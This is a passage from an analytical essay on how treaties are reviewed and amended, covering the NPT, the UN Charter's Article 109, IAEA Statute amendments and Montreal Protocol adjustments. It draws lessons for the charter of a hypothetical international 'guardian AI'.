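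These conferences review how the treaty is working, and nobody has ever amended its text. But the treaty also contained a deadline that its parties could not safely ignore. After 25 years, a majority of them had to decide whether to extend it permanently or for a fixed period. In 1995 the nuclear powers wanted a permanent extension and had to offer something in return. The parties agreed to one, together with a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution on the Middle East. States without nuclear weapons gave up the bargaining power they had that year by agreeing to the permanent extension, and later conferences had no comparable deadline.

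A review clause therefore needs a date for the review and a rule for what happens if the members do nothing. That rule is much harder to write for a guardian AI. If its mandate expired, any state that wanted it gone could wait out the negotiations, and the world might lose its protection on a known date. If the mandate continued, whoever benefited from it would have a strong reason to stall, as governments did after 1955. A milder default might work better, such as letting the guardian's most intrusive powers lapse until the members renewed them while its basic protections continued. Without such a default, a fixed schedule, such as the three-yearly reviews in some drafts for a global AI authority, guarantees only that a meeting will take place.

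### The campaign to revive Article 109

A civil society coalition is campaigning for the conference to be held. It launched in New York on 22 September 2025 as the Article 109 Coalition, a new name for the Coalition for UN Charter Reform. Mary Robinson, the former Irish president and UN human rights chief, gave the main speech, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Article 109 coalition pushes for UN Charter review in New York*. The coalition's launch statement, in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Article 109 coalition launches at UNGA* (2025), lists diplomats, UN officials and scholars among its founders. The foundation also supports the coalition.

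The Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter* sets out a plan to recruit at least six governments as champions, win an Assembly vote in 2027, and open the conference in 2030 after consultations around the world. In January 2026 Heba Aly, director of the Article 109 Coalition, called for a "fundamental reclamation" of the UN Charter (Cserep, 2026, *Heba Aly on the fight to give two-thirds of the world*). In June the Club de Madrid, a forum of former heads of state and government, endorsed a review conference to "rebalance power" and help international organisations raise money, according to the coalition's *Former world leaders call for invoking Article 109 in Madrid* (2026).

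Serving governments have said less. Truthdig counted three interventions within six weeks in 2026. In the General Assembly, Romania called for Article 109 to be invoked. In the Security Council, India discussed the mandate for a review, and Andorra raised the subject with candidates for Council seats. Only Romania plainly called for a conference, and the campaign needs 129 votes.

Supporters of a conference might argue that it needs fewer votes because the Assembly already decided in 1955 to hold one and now only has to choose a date. Menon assumed at the time that a simple majority could settle the timing, and a majority is now 97 members. But paragraph 1 of Article 109 requires two-thirds of the members to fix the "date and place", and paragraph 3 relaxed that rule for one session only. A conference called by 97 votes would begin with a dispute over whether it was lawful, which would be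 a poor start because all five permanent members must ratify its results.

### Would a conference help if nobody ratified the result?

In 1955 the United States argued in a position paper that a review of the UN Charter would be useful "even if no changes result", because it would show how flexible the Charter already was and where states refused to commit themselves further. Members could also agree on better procedures that needed no amendment. Carlos Romulo of the Philippines told the Assembly that if the UN was too weak to stand honest self-examination, it was "living on borrowed time".

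The later enlargement of the Security Council gives some support to Lodge's idea of building public pressure on a permanent member. France and the Soviet Union voted against the enlargement but later ratified it, though it did not require a review conference. Bellion-Jourdan (2026), in *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*, places more hope in the design of the negotiations and argues that new methods could get around the deadlock caused by habitual diplomacy.

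Opponents have long warned that a review would reopen commitments that were hard to reach. In 1959 the Soviet Union, Romania and Poland recalled how difficult it had been to reconcile different political systems in 1945, and said that a superficial review could plunge the UN into "disorder and uncertainty". The ratification rule addresses much of this concern, because a failed conference would leave the law unchanged. Such a conference could still do political damage, since a government that had spent weeks attacking a rule in public might find that rule easier to break.

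The danger of raising false hopes is more serious. At a conference, the debate on the veto would attract the most attention but be the least likely to change anything. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have had a similar disappointment for decades, as the nuclear powers accepted disarmament commitments at one review conference and fell short of them by the next. The treaty has survived, but many of the frustrated states negotiated a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017 and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

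## Ratification thresholds: the IAEA Statute

No member of the IAEA has a veto over amendments to its Statute, not even the United States, Russia or China. Yet two amendments that the General Conference approved on 1 October 1999 still have no legal force, because too few members have ratified them.

### How Article XVIII works

Article XVIII of the Statute, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), allows any member to propose an amendment. The Director General must send the text to every member at least 90 days before the General Conference considers it. The Conference must consider the Board of Governors' observations before it decides. Approval requires two-thirds of the members present and voting.

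After that, two-thirds of all the members must ratify the amendment (the Statute says "accept"), with the United States government as depositary. The amendment then comes into force "for all members", including those that never accepted it, although a member unwilling to accept it may leave the Agency.

The two-thirds rule is much easier to meet at the Conference than afterwards. The Agency has 181 members, and 91 make a quorum. If only 91 attended and all of them voted, 61 votes would approve an amendment, but 121 members would still have to accept it.

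The Board can comment on a proposal but cannot reject it. Article XVIII doesn't cover what happens if the Board submits no observations, so a hostile Board might be able to delay a proposal for a while.

The drafters gave the leading nuclear states of the 1950s a special role in launching the Agency. The Statute could enter into force only after 18 states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Amendments have no such condition. Any 121 members can bring one into force, and at least 61 must withhold acceptance to block one.

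### The three amendments in force

The IAEA says it has amended its Statute three times, each time changing Article VI, on the composition of the Board. The Agency's inspections have expanded greatly since 1957, but through means other than amendment.

| Approved | Entry into force | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 31 January 1963 | Board enlarged from 23 to 25 members |
| 1970 | 1 June 1973 | Board enlarged from 25 to 34 members |
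| 1984 | 28 December 1989 | Seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology raised from nine to ten |

Each amendment took about twice as long to enter into force as the one before. The first took a little over a year, the second almost three years and the third more than five, although the third made the smallest change. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but the next amendment was delayed much longer.

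### The enlargement of 1999

By 1999 members had been arguing about the Board's composition for more than 20 years. The outgoing Board fills 13 of the 35 seats by designating the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology and the most advanced member in each region that has none of the ten. The General Conference elects the other 22, mostly by region. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (1999) would enlarge the Board to 43 and fix the number of designated seats for each region.

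| Region | Elected seats now | Elected seats if amended | Designated seats if amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Latin America | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Western Europe | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Africa | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Far East | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Shared between regions | 2 | 3 | 0 |
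| Total | 22 | 25 | 18 |

Japan had proposed the basic text in 1998. The Board's observations, in the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1999), show that its members disagreed about how large the Board should be. Some saw no need to enlarge it but would accept six more seats as a compromise, while many wanted eight. The Board therefore made no recommendation on size, and the Conference settled the number. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1999), Iran's delegate credited the European Union with making agreement possible by giving up its limit of six.

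The 90-day rule gave members little protection against a late change. The Director General had circulated the earlier proposals in time, but the compromise text reached a committee of the Conference only the day before the final decision. Syria's delegate complained that members had no chance to discuss it properly. Chile's delegate joined the consensus but deplored how the negotiators had treated Latin America, the only region to lose an elected seat.

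The most contentious part was a new paragraph K, which adds a condition to those in Article XVIII. Even after two-thirds of the members accept the amendment, the new seats will not exist until the Board adopts a list assigning every member to a region and the General Conference confirms that list. Both decisions require 90 per cent of those present and voting.

Regions matter because a state that belongs to none of them cannot compete for an elected seat. Israel was the hardest case, and Iraq's delegate warned of difficulties if it joined the Middle East and South Asia group, citing Israel's nuclear weapons and its refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Japan's original text would have let two-thirds majorities adopt the list and barred moving a state to another region without its consent. To break the deadlock, the Board's chairman, Miroslav Gregoric of Slovenia, proposed raising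 the threshold to 90 per cent and dropping the right of consent. According to a note to his proposal, four votes on the Board, or about ten in the Conference, would be enough to block the list.

Iran, Syria and Iraq objected to paragraph K. Iran's delegate, Salehi, warned that a dispute over the list would block the whole enlargement. Syria's delegate proposed splitting the first sentence in two, so that the enlargement could take effect without the list. The Conference adopted the text unchanged and without a vote. Although the amendment procedure gives no member a veto, the adopted text lets a handful of states keep the enlargement from taking effect.

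The regional problem remains unsolved. In 2023 Kazakhstan drew up a list of 17 members that belonged to no regional group, and the General Conference included it in a resolution, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advocates for Sovereign Equality of IAEA Member States* (2023). Agreement among 90 per cent of the members also looks unlikely at present. In June 2026 the Board passed a resolution on Iran's uranium by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, according to Reuters' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks, diplomats say* (2026). That is 87.5 per cent excluding abstentions, so even this comfortable majority would have failed the test in paragraph K. In September the General Conference adopted none of its five customary resolutions, according to Russia's mission in Vienna, cited by the state news agency РИА Новости in *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году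 не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026).

### A threshold that moves

The enlargement is still far from the vote on regions because too few members have accepted it. In July 2019, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2019), 62 members had accepted it and it needed 114, a gap of 52. Two years later no other member had accepted it, and the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2021) put the requirement at 116. By June 2025 acceptances had risen to 68, but the Agency had kept admitting members, and the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) gives a requirement of 120, which again leaves a gap of 52.

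| Date | Acceptances needed | Acceptances received | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | 114 | 62 | 52 |
| July 2021 | 116 | 62 | 54 |
| June 2025 | 120 | 68 | 52 |
| September 2026 | 121 | 70 | 51 |
| After Timor-Leste joins | 122 | 70 | 52 |

The number of acceptances required rises as membership grows because Article XVIII requires acceptance by two-thirds of all current members, not just those that belonged when the Conference approved the text. Three new members raise the requirement by two. If none of them accepts the amendment, two older members have to accept it to keep the number of acceptances still needed from growing, while if all three accept, that number falls by one.

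The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* records that Niger accepted the amendment in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026, bringing the total to 70 acceptances. In September 2026 the General Conference approved Timor-Leste as the Agency's 182nd member, according to 央视新闻's *国际原子能机构批准东帝汶入会申请* (2026), a report by Chinese state television. Timor-Leste still had to deposit its acceptance of the Statute. When it joins, the number of acceptances still needed will return to 52 unless it or another member also accepts the amendment.

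But membership growth is not the main reason for the failure. The Agency had about 130 members in October 1999, so even a fixed threshold would have required about 87 acceptances, well above the 70 deposited so far. Acceptances also slowed, with 41 deposited by the end of 2004 and only 29 in the two decades since.

A global AI authority might have a worse problem with a moving threshold, because it could start small and grow quickly. If 45 states founded it, an amendment approved in the first year would need 30 ratifications, but if membership reached 180 before 30 states had ratified, it would need 120. The authority would probably discover the worst faults in its charter during those early years.

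### Two-year budgets

The second amendment of 1999 is much less controversial. Article XIV of the Statute requires the Board to submit a budget every year, and the amendment would allow one budget to cover two years. The Board recommended it, and the record of the plenary meeting shows no objection. In the IAEA's *Biennial Budgeting* (2004), the secretariat estimated that the change would save $50,000 in printing, translation and interpretation, plus staff time worth about $140,000. It added that the Agency was apparently the last organisation in the UN system still approving its budget annually.

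This amendment has fewer acceptances than the enlargement. It had 34 by August 2004 and 62 by July 2025, with no new ones in the preceding year, according to the IAEA's *Amendement de l'article XIV.A du Statut* (2025). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article XIV, paragraph A, of the Statute* still listed 62 in June 2026, 59 short of the present requirement.

Meanwhile the Agency gets much of the benefit already. It plans its programme two years at a time. Since 2002 the secretariat has been able to carry money left over from delayed activities into the second year rather than surrender it. For the second year, members receive a short update on prices and significant changes instead of a full review of the programme. The General Conference still has to approve each year's money separately.

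The Board did this by approving new procedures and changes to the Agency's financial regulations, without waiting for any parliament. That was sensible, but it left governments with less reason to ratify the amendment, since ratification would now mostly save paperwork.

### Why governments don't ratify changes they support

Even when nobody objects, officials have to translate the text and consult other ministries. In the legislature, an amendment about seats on the IAEA's board competes for time with bills that voters care about. Like Article 108 of the UN Charter, Article XVIII sets no deadline for ratification, so a government can keep postponing it.

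A government also gains almost nothing by ratifying early. The amendment takes effect only when the last necessary acceptance arrives, and it then applies to every member. A state that never ratified would have the same chance of a new seat as one that ratified in 2000.

The lists of acceptances suggest that neglect explains more of the missing acceptances than opposition does. All 27 current members of the European Union have accepted the enlargement, although the EU had wanted a smaller one. Only ten African states have accepted it, although the African Group demanded at least seven more seats in 1999 and Africa would gain an elected seat. European governments had less to gain, but they probably have more officials whose job is to process treaties.

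Comparing the two amendments supports the same conclusion. Of the Agency's 181 members, 105 have accepted neither, and it seems unlikely that so many governments object to two-year budgets. Another 56 have accepted both, and 51 of them deposited the two acceptances on the same day. A government that gets round to the subject usually deals with both amendments together.

Some governments seem to be holding back deliberately. Iran and Syria, which objected to paragraph K in 1999, have accepted the budget amendment but not the enlargement. China, Russia and the United States have accepted neither. They may be quietly refusing or may consider the amendments a low priority, and the record of acceptances doesn't show which.

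The Agency has responded mainly by reminding members to accept the amendments. The General Conference urged them to accept the budget amendment at 20 consecutive annual sessions, from 2005 to 2024. Successive Directors General have written to foreign ministers and raised the enlargement in meetings with governments, and the secretariat offers help with legislation. The IAEA's legal office warns in a leaflet that the number of acceptances required keeps rising. Four members accepted the enlargement between the 2023 and 2025 reports, so this work may have helped a little. At that rate, the gap would take decades to close even if no other state joined the Agency.

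### Remedies and their costs

The Agency cannot easily fix Article XVIII, because changing it would require the same 121 acceptances. The remedies are more useful to people drafting a new treaty.

Drafters could count only the states that were members when the text was adopted. This stops the threshold from rising, but it would bind newer members, now more than a quarter of the Agency, to a change they had no part in approving. It would be fairer to make each new member accept all pending amendments when it joins, since it could read them before deciding. About 50 states have joined the Agency since October 1999, and very few of them have accepted the enlargement. If all of them had done so on joining, the amendment would now be within a few acceptances of its threshold. However, a state that wanted to join but disliked a pending amendment would have to accept it or stay out.

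A deadline would give officials a reason to take up the amendment this year. There is some evidence for this from the UN, whose members met the General Assembly's target date for enlarging the Security Council. The IAEA's 1999 resolution only urged members to act "as soon as possible". The comparison is imperfect, because governments care more about seats on the Security Council than seats on the IAEA Board. The UN's date was also only a request, so missing it would not have made the amendment lapse. A binding deadline would let opponents block an amendment simply by waiting. With a ten-year limit, the enlargement of the Board would have lapsed in 2009 with 49 acceptances, and members would have had to reopen a bargain that took them more than 20 years to reach.

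Tacit acceptance, which counts a state's silence after a deadline as consent, deals most directly with neglect because only governments that object have to act. It would very probably have brought two-year budgets into force long ago. But it would also bind states whose officials had overlooked the notice, and it could bypass parliaments that have a constitutional right to approve treaties. The states least able to ratify on time may also be the least able to study a proposal and object on time.

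A government's silence is riskier when it helps to give a guardian AI a new power over everyone than when it helps to remove a power the system does not need. A mistaken removal could often be reversed, but the government might notice a new power only when it was too late to object.

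## Adjustments that bind without ratification: the Montreal Protocol

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can change the date by which factories must stop making a listed chemical. Such a change, called an adjustment, usually binds every party within ten months, without a vote in any national legislature. The IAEA, by contrast, has waited since 1999 for enough members to ratify a two-year budget. Parties to the protocol have adopted adjustments at seven meetings since 1990. The first two sets of adjustments led to a ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, where the parties had originally promised only to halve their use.

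### The steps of an adjustment

Article 2(9) sets out the procedure. Its current wording is in *Article 2*, from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the protocol.

The parties may adopt an adjustment only on the basis of assessments under Article 6, which requires them to assess the control measures at least every four years, starting in 1990. Before each assessment, panels of experts report to the parties on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its costs. The parties can also ask for extra reports between the main assessments.

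The Secretariat must then send any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. That is about twice the notice the IAEA Statute requires for an amendment, and it gives governments time to consult their chemical industries.

At the meeting, the parties must make "every effort" to reach consensus, meaning that no party formally objects. As a last resort, they may vote. Adoption then needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other parties.

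The UN Secretary-General, as depositary, then notifies every party. The adjustment binds all of them six months after the notice goes out, unless the decision sets another date. For example, the parties adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and most of it took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The notice had taken about two months to prepare.

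Governments can use those six months only to prepare. An objection made during that time has no legal effect under Article 2(9), whereas tacit acceptance would let a government escape the change by objecting.

### From a consumption test to a double majority

The original 1987 version of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* also required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so the countries that used the most CFCs had the most power to block a cut. This rule had a practical rationale, since a cut that the largest users rejected would have done little for the ozone layer. But it gave little weight to developing countries, which used little of these chemicals at the time and expected to need more.

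The London Amendment, whose text is in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), replaced the consumption test with a double majority, which requires a majority in each of two groups. The first group is the "Article 5 parties", developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person of the first listed substances, and the second is all other parties.

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose that 100 parties vote, 60 of them developing countries, and that all 100 together consume 1,000 tonnes. A two-thirds majority is 67 votes.

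| | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| Developing countries in favour | 27 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Other parties in favour | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Total in favour | 67 | 71 |
| Consumption of those in favour | 900 tonnes | 370 tonnes |
| Result under the 1987 rule | Adopted | Rejected |
| Result under the 1990 rule | Rejected | Adopted |

Proposal A might be an early ban that suits rich countries with substitutes ready. The old rule would let those countries impose it on developing countries, which the new rule prevents. Proposal B has broad support in both groups, but the 29 parties against it include the largest users, who could have blocked it under the old rule but not the new one.

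The protocol now has 198 parties, about 50 of them outside the developing group. If all of them voted, any 67 could block an adjustment by denying it two-thirds. Developing countries could reach that number before half of them opposed the adjustment, so the separate majority gives them almost no extra protection. It matters much more to the industrialised parties, because about 26 of them could stop a change that everyone else wanted. The rule would have worked quite differently in 1990, when far fewer developing countries had joined. A double majority written for a small founding membership can protect a different group once the membership has grown.

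### What an adjustment can and cannot change

An adjustment can change how much of a listed substance the parties may produce or consume, and by when. It can also correct the figures for how strongly a substance depletes ozone or warms the climate. Some adjustments are tiny. One from 1995, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, replaced "Three point one" with "Two point eight" in the formula that caps hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), less harmful substitutes for CFCs.

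The adjustment power covers only substances already on the protocol's lists. Under Article 2(10), adding a new substance requires the amendment procedure of the protocol's parent treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention, so the change binds only states that ratify it. Changes to the trade rules, the fund for developing countries or the voting rule itself also need an amendment.

The original text was less clear about new substances. It referred to the same amendment procedure, but added that a decision to list a substance "shall become effective" if two-thirds of the parties present and voting accepted it. On one reading, a vote alone could have extended the protocol to any chemical. The London Amendment deleted the sentence about the two-thirds vote. The parties adopted that amendment at the same meeting where they first used their narrower power to tighten existing controls.

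The parties cannot use an adjustment to limit nitrous oxide, for example. Even if all of them wanted a limit, they would have to amend the protocol first. In July 2026 Lesotho asked the expert panels for information on nitrous oxide, arguing that it is the last ozone-depleting substance the protocol does not control. Lesotho later withdrew the request but said it might raise the matter again, according to the *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on environmental negotiations.

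Adjustments can loosen controls as well as tighten them. In 2018 the parties expanded the uses of HCFCs permitted after 2020 to include servicing existing fire-protection equipment and making rocket engines. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/2* cites a 2018 report in which the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel found a continuing need for HCFCs in laboratories, among other uses. Current law requires the same majority to loosen a control as to tighten one.

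Under the 1987 text, a planned 50% cut in CFCs would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of total consumption, decided to cancel it. A vote to tighten controls had to represent only half of consumption. Drafters of a guardian AI's charter might want a similar asymmetry, with a lower threshold for narrowing the system's powers than for widening them.

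### CFCs from a 50% cut to a ban

In 1987 the parties put five CFCs on the first list. They agreed to freeze consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, then reduce it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. They set no date for a complete phase-out, although the preamble gave the elimination of ozone-depleting substances as the ultimate objective.

The first adjustment, adopted in London in June 1990, brought the 50% limit forward to January 1995 and added a 15% limit from 1997 and a ban from 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties brought the schedule forward again. The consolidated text of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets a limit of 25% from January 1994 and zero from January 1996, except for uses the parties agree are essential, such as asthma inhalers.

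The table applies the three schedules to an industrialised country that consumed 100 tonnes of these CFCs in 1986. Each figure is the limit in tonnes at the start of the year.

| Year | 1987 schedule | After the 1990 adjustment | After the 1992 adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Developing countries had ten years beyond the London schedule, so their phase-out date was 2010. No party ratified either adjustment because ratification was not required.

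The parties used both procedures for CFCs at the London meeting, which allows an unusually close comparison. They tightened controls on the five original CFCs by adjustment, which took effect in March 1991. They brought ten more CFCs under control through the London Amendment, which entered into force seventeen months later, in August 1992, and only for the parties that had ratified it.

Once the amendment was in force, however, the parties could adjust the limits on the new substances too. Three months later, in Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the amendment's phase-out date for the solvent methyl chloroform from 2005 to 1996. A state that had not ratified the London Amendment had no limit on methyl chloroform to tighten, so this adjustment added nothing to its obligations.

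### Seven rounds and no votes

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* collects the texts the parties have adopted. The table shows the main changes and compares when each took effect with when any amendment adopted at the same meeting did.

| Meeting | Main changes by adjustment | Adjustments in force | Amendment in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Ban on the five original CFCs and on halons, used in fire extinguishers, from 2000 | March 1991 | August 1992 |
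| Copenhagen, 1992 | CFC ban moved to 1996 and halon ban to 1994; faster phase-out of substances added in 1990 | September 1993 | June 1994 |
| Vienna, 1995 | Lower cap on HCFCs; phase-out date for the pesticide methyl bromide | August 1996, for most | None adopted |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide phase-out in industrialised countries moved from 2010 to 2005 | June 1998 | November 1999 |
| Beijing, 1999 | Limits on what industrialised countries may produce to supply developing ones | July 2000 | February 2002 |
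| Montreal, 2007 | HCFC phase-out in developing countries moved from 2040 to 2030 | May 2008 | None adopted |
| Quito, 2018 | More permitted uses of HCFCs after 2020 | June 2019 | None adopted |

At the four meetings that used both procedures, the adjustments took effect between nine and nineteen months before the amendment. The larger difference came afterwards, because the adjustments already covered every party, while the parties had to keep asking one another to ratify the amendments. The Ozone Secretariat lists 31 decisions on ratification between 1991 and 2025. All four amendments now have 197 ratifications.

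The double majority has been available since 1992, but the parties have never voted on an adjustment or anything else. In July 2026 they held an extraordinary meeting to settle a dispute over who should sit on the committee that examines non-compliance. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that Megumi Seki, the Secretariat's head, hoped to avoid a vote, which "would be a first under the Montreal Protocol". The parties approved the members by acclamation.

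This makes the voting rule's effect hard to judge. Consensus gives each party a veto in practice, but a party that blocks a decision knows the others could vote, which may make it readier to compromise. Or the parties may value consensus so highly that the rule hardly matters. When they deadlocked over methyl bromide exemptions in November 2003, they called another meeting for the following March and reached agreement there.

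The 2018 adjustment appears to be the most recent. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) lists 20 decisions from that year's meeting and mentions no adjustment. The parties did review one limit that year. When they accelerated the HCFC phase-out in 2007, they let developing countries keep using 2.5% of their baseline to service existing cooling equipment between 2030 and 2040, and scheduled a review of that allowance for 2025. Delegates discussed it in July 2025 and agreed to keep it, without a formal decision. This small review clause worked better than Article 109 of the UN Charter, partly because everyone knew which number was under review and that it would remain in force unless the parties changed it.

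The parties met again in Kigali, Rwanda, from 2 to 7 November 2026 and adopted 22 decisions. The Ozone Secretariat's account covers money for developing countries, a new method of destroying chemicals and the organisation of the expert panels, but does not include any adjustment.

Article 6 ensures that the parties receive expert evidence regularly, but the same two meetings show that they don't have to act on it. In 2025 the panels reported that emissions of HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, were between 9.6 and 13.3 kilotonnes higher than countries' reports could explain. The parties responded in 2026 by encouraging governments to share data voluntarily and asking for more analysis. A stricter limit might not have helped, since nobody knew where the extra gas was coming from.

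### The Kigali Amendment

HFC-23 is one of the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and HCFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but some warm the climate thousands of times more strongly than carbon dioxide. The protocol did not list them, so the parties could not control them by adjustment.

Negotiations on an amendment took seven years and ended after an all-night session in Kigali on 15 October 2016, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) recounts. Industrialised countries agreed to cut HFCs by 85% by 2036, starting in 2019. Most developing countries started in 2024 and must cut HFCs by 80% by 2045. A smaller group of developing countries will start in 2028 and must cut them by 85% by 2047.

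The Kigali Amendment needed only 20 ratifications, about a tenth of the parties, and had them more than a year before it entered into force on 1 January 2019. The threshold could be this low because Kigali, unlike an IAEA amendment, binds only the parties that ratify it. Willing governments could start without waiting for the others, which remained free to carry on as before.

Ratifications rose from 169 in November 2025 to 176 a year later. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), the 22 parties still outside in mid-November were:

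- in Africa, Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Sudan
- in Asia and the Middle East, Afghanistan, Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Myanmar, Qatar, the State of Palestine, Timor-Leste, Uzbekistan and Yemen
- in the Americas, Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Guyana, Jamaica and Suriname
- in Europe, Monaco and Ukraine.

Several of these countries have been at war or in political turmoil, and others have very small administrations. Lack of capacity probably explains more of the list than opposition does, as with the IAEA's missing acceptances.

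If HFCs had already been on the protocol's lists, the same deal could have bound all 198 parties by the middle of 2017. But governments probably would not have accepted such a power in 1987. They had joined a treaty to protect the ozone layer, and HFCs are a climate problem. India and Saudi Arabia, among others, argued for years that HFCs belonged under the climate treaties instead. Fresh consent is worth the delay for decisions like this one, which extended the protocol to a new kind of harm.

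The Kigali Amendment also extended the adjustment power in Article 2(9) to HFCs and their global warming potentials, so the parties can tighten the HFC schedule for every state that has ratified the amendment without a new round of ratification.

### The problem of consent

A legislature that approved the protocol in 1988 agreed to a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998. Five years later its country had a legal duty to stop using them by 1996, though the legislature had never voted on the change. The government's delegates may have joined the consensus, but a treaty normally needs more than a delegate's agreement. An adjustment also binds parties that did not attend the meeting. Critics say such arrangements let officials make law abroad that they would otherwise have to defend in parliament.

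An American court considered a version of this objection in 2006. The 1997 adjustment required industrialised countries to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties approved. In March 2004 the parties approved 8,942 tonnes for critical uses in the United States. Up to 7,659 tonnes could come from new production, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. Two of their decisions added conditions, including that governments should take available stocks into account and make all feasible efforts to reduce the need for methyl bromide.

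The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full amounts. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the EPA had broken the conditions by not subtracting the country's large stockpile from new production and by letting other users draw on the stockpile. The court had to decide whether the parties' decisions were law that American courts could enforce.

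The court held that the decisions were not law. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Randolph (2006) wrote that if they were, either Congress had given lawmaking power to an international body, or it had allowed people to amend a treaty without the president's signature or the Senate's approval. He thought both would raise serious constitutional problems. The court did not have to resolve them because it found it more plausible that the decisions were political commitments, which governments enforce through negotiation.

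Randolph compared the decisions to a speed limit of 45 miles per hour agreed at a meeting of the members of a fuel-saving treaty. He argued that nobody would think the meeting had changed American law. He also noted that the protocol gave no details of the conditions for critical uses. The parties had only agreed to agree later, and courts do not usually enforce such promises. The other parties' behaviour supported his reading, since they met again after the EPA's rule took effect and did not start non-compliance proceedings against the United States.

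Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on an international law blog, noted that commentators were especially drawn to the passage on delegation. But the ruling does not cover adjustments. Both sides agreed that the disputed decisions were not adjustments, and the court pointed out that Congress had written adjustments into the statute. The Clean Air Act defines the protocol to include any adjustments the parties have adopted and any amendments in force. Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the holding was "precise and limited".

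Randolph's worry could still extend to adjustments, because in 1990 Congress accepted a category of rules that had not yet been written. Congress later became more cautious about methyl bromide. It told the EPA to follow the protocol's phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and to be no stricter. If the parties had then adopted an earlier phase-out date, the United States would have had an international duty that the EPA could not carry out without a new statute.

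Defenders of adjustments reply that the parties did consent in advance to a limited power, because Article 2(9) was in the text that every legislature approved. The power covers only listed substances, and the parties can use it only after an expert assessment, six months' notice and an attempt at consensus. A party that finds the result intolerable can withdraw. Legislatures delegate similarly at home when they let an agency set the safe level of a pollutant. Since the parties have decided everything by consensus, no government has yet had an adjustment imposed on it over its formal objection.

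This is a good answer to the charge that states never consented, but the power is broader than it sounds. Article 2(9) limits which substances the parties may adjust, but not how far. Through adjustments, the parties went from a 50% cut in the five original CFCs to a ban. Governments had notice that this could happen, because the preamble named elimination as the goal. Without such notice, a power to change numbers could turn a modest obligation into a drastic one that nobody had foreseen.

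The same gap would matter in a guardian AI's charter. Suppose the charter let the system inspect any computer above a certain capacity, and let members adjust that threshold by vote. A small reduction might only keep up with technical progress, while a large one could expose every home computer to inspection. Formally, both would be adjustments to a number already in the text. The drafters could limit this risk by capping the size of each change or by setting a minimum that only a ratified amendment could lower.

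An adjustment also has to go through national institutions before it affects people. In the United States, the EPA has to write a rule under a statute, Congress can change that statute, and anyone with standing can challenge the rule in court. If a guardian AI applied adjusted limits directly, its charter would have to provide another way to challenge them before they took effect.

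## What happens to members that disagree with a change

A change to a treaty may bind a state that opposed it, exempt that state, or allow it to withdraw from the treaty. Exemption is the default in treaty law. Amendments to the UN Charter and the IAEA Statute instead bind every member, while the Montreal Protocol binds every member to some kinds of change and exempts opponents from others. The three treaties also differ in how easily a dissatisfied member can withdraw.

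### Leaving the United Nations

The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause because the delegates at San Francisco deliberately left one out. Uruguay and some other delegations wanted membership to be compulsory for every state, with no right to leave. Others answered that nobody could hold a sovereign state in the organisation against its will. The committee on membership wrote a declaration instead of a clause. *Origin and Evolution*, part of the UN yearbook for 1946–47, reprints the declaration.

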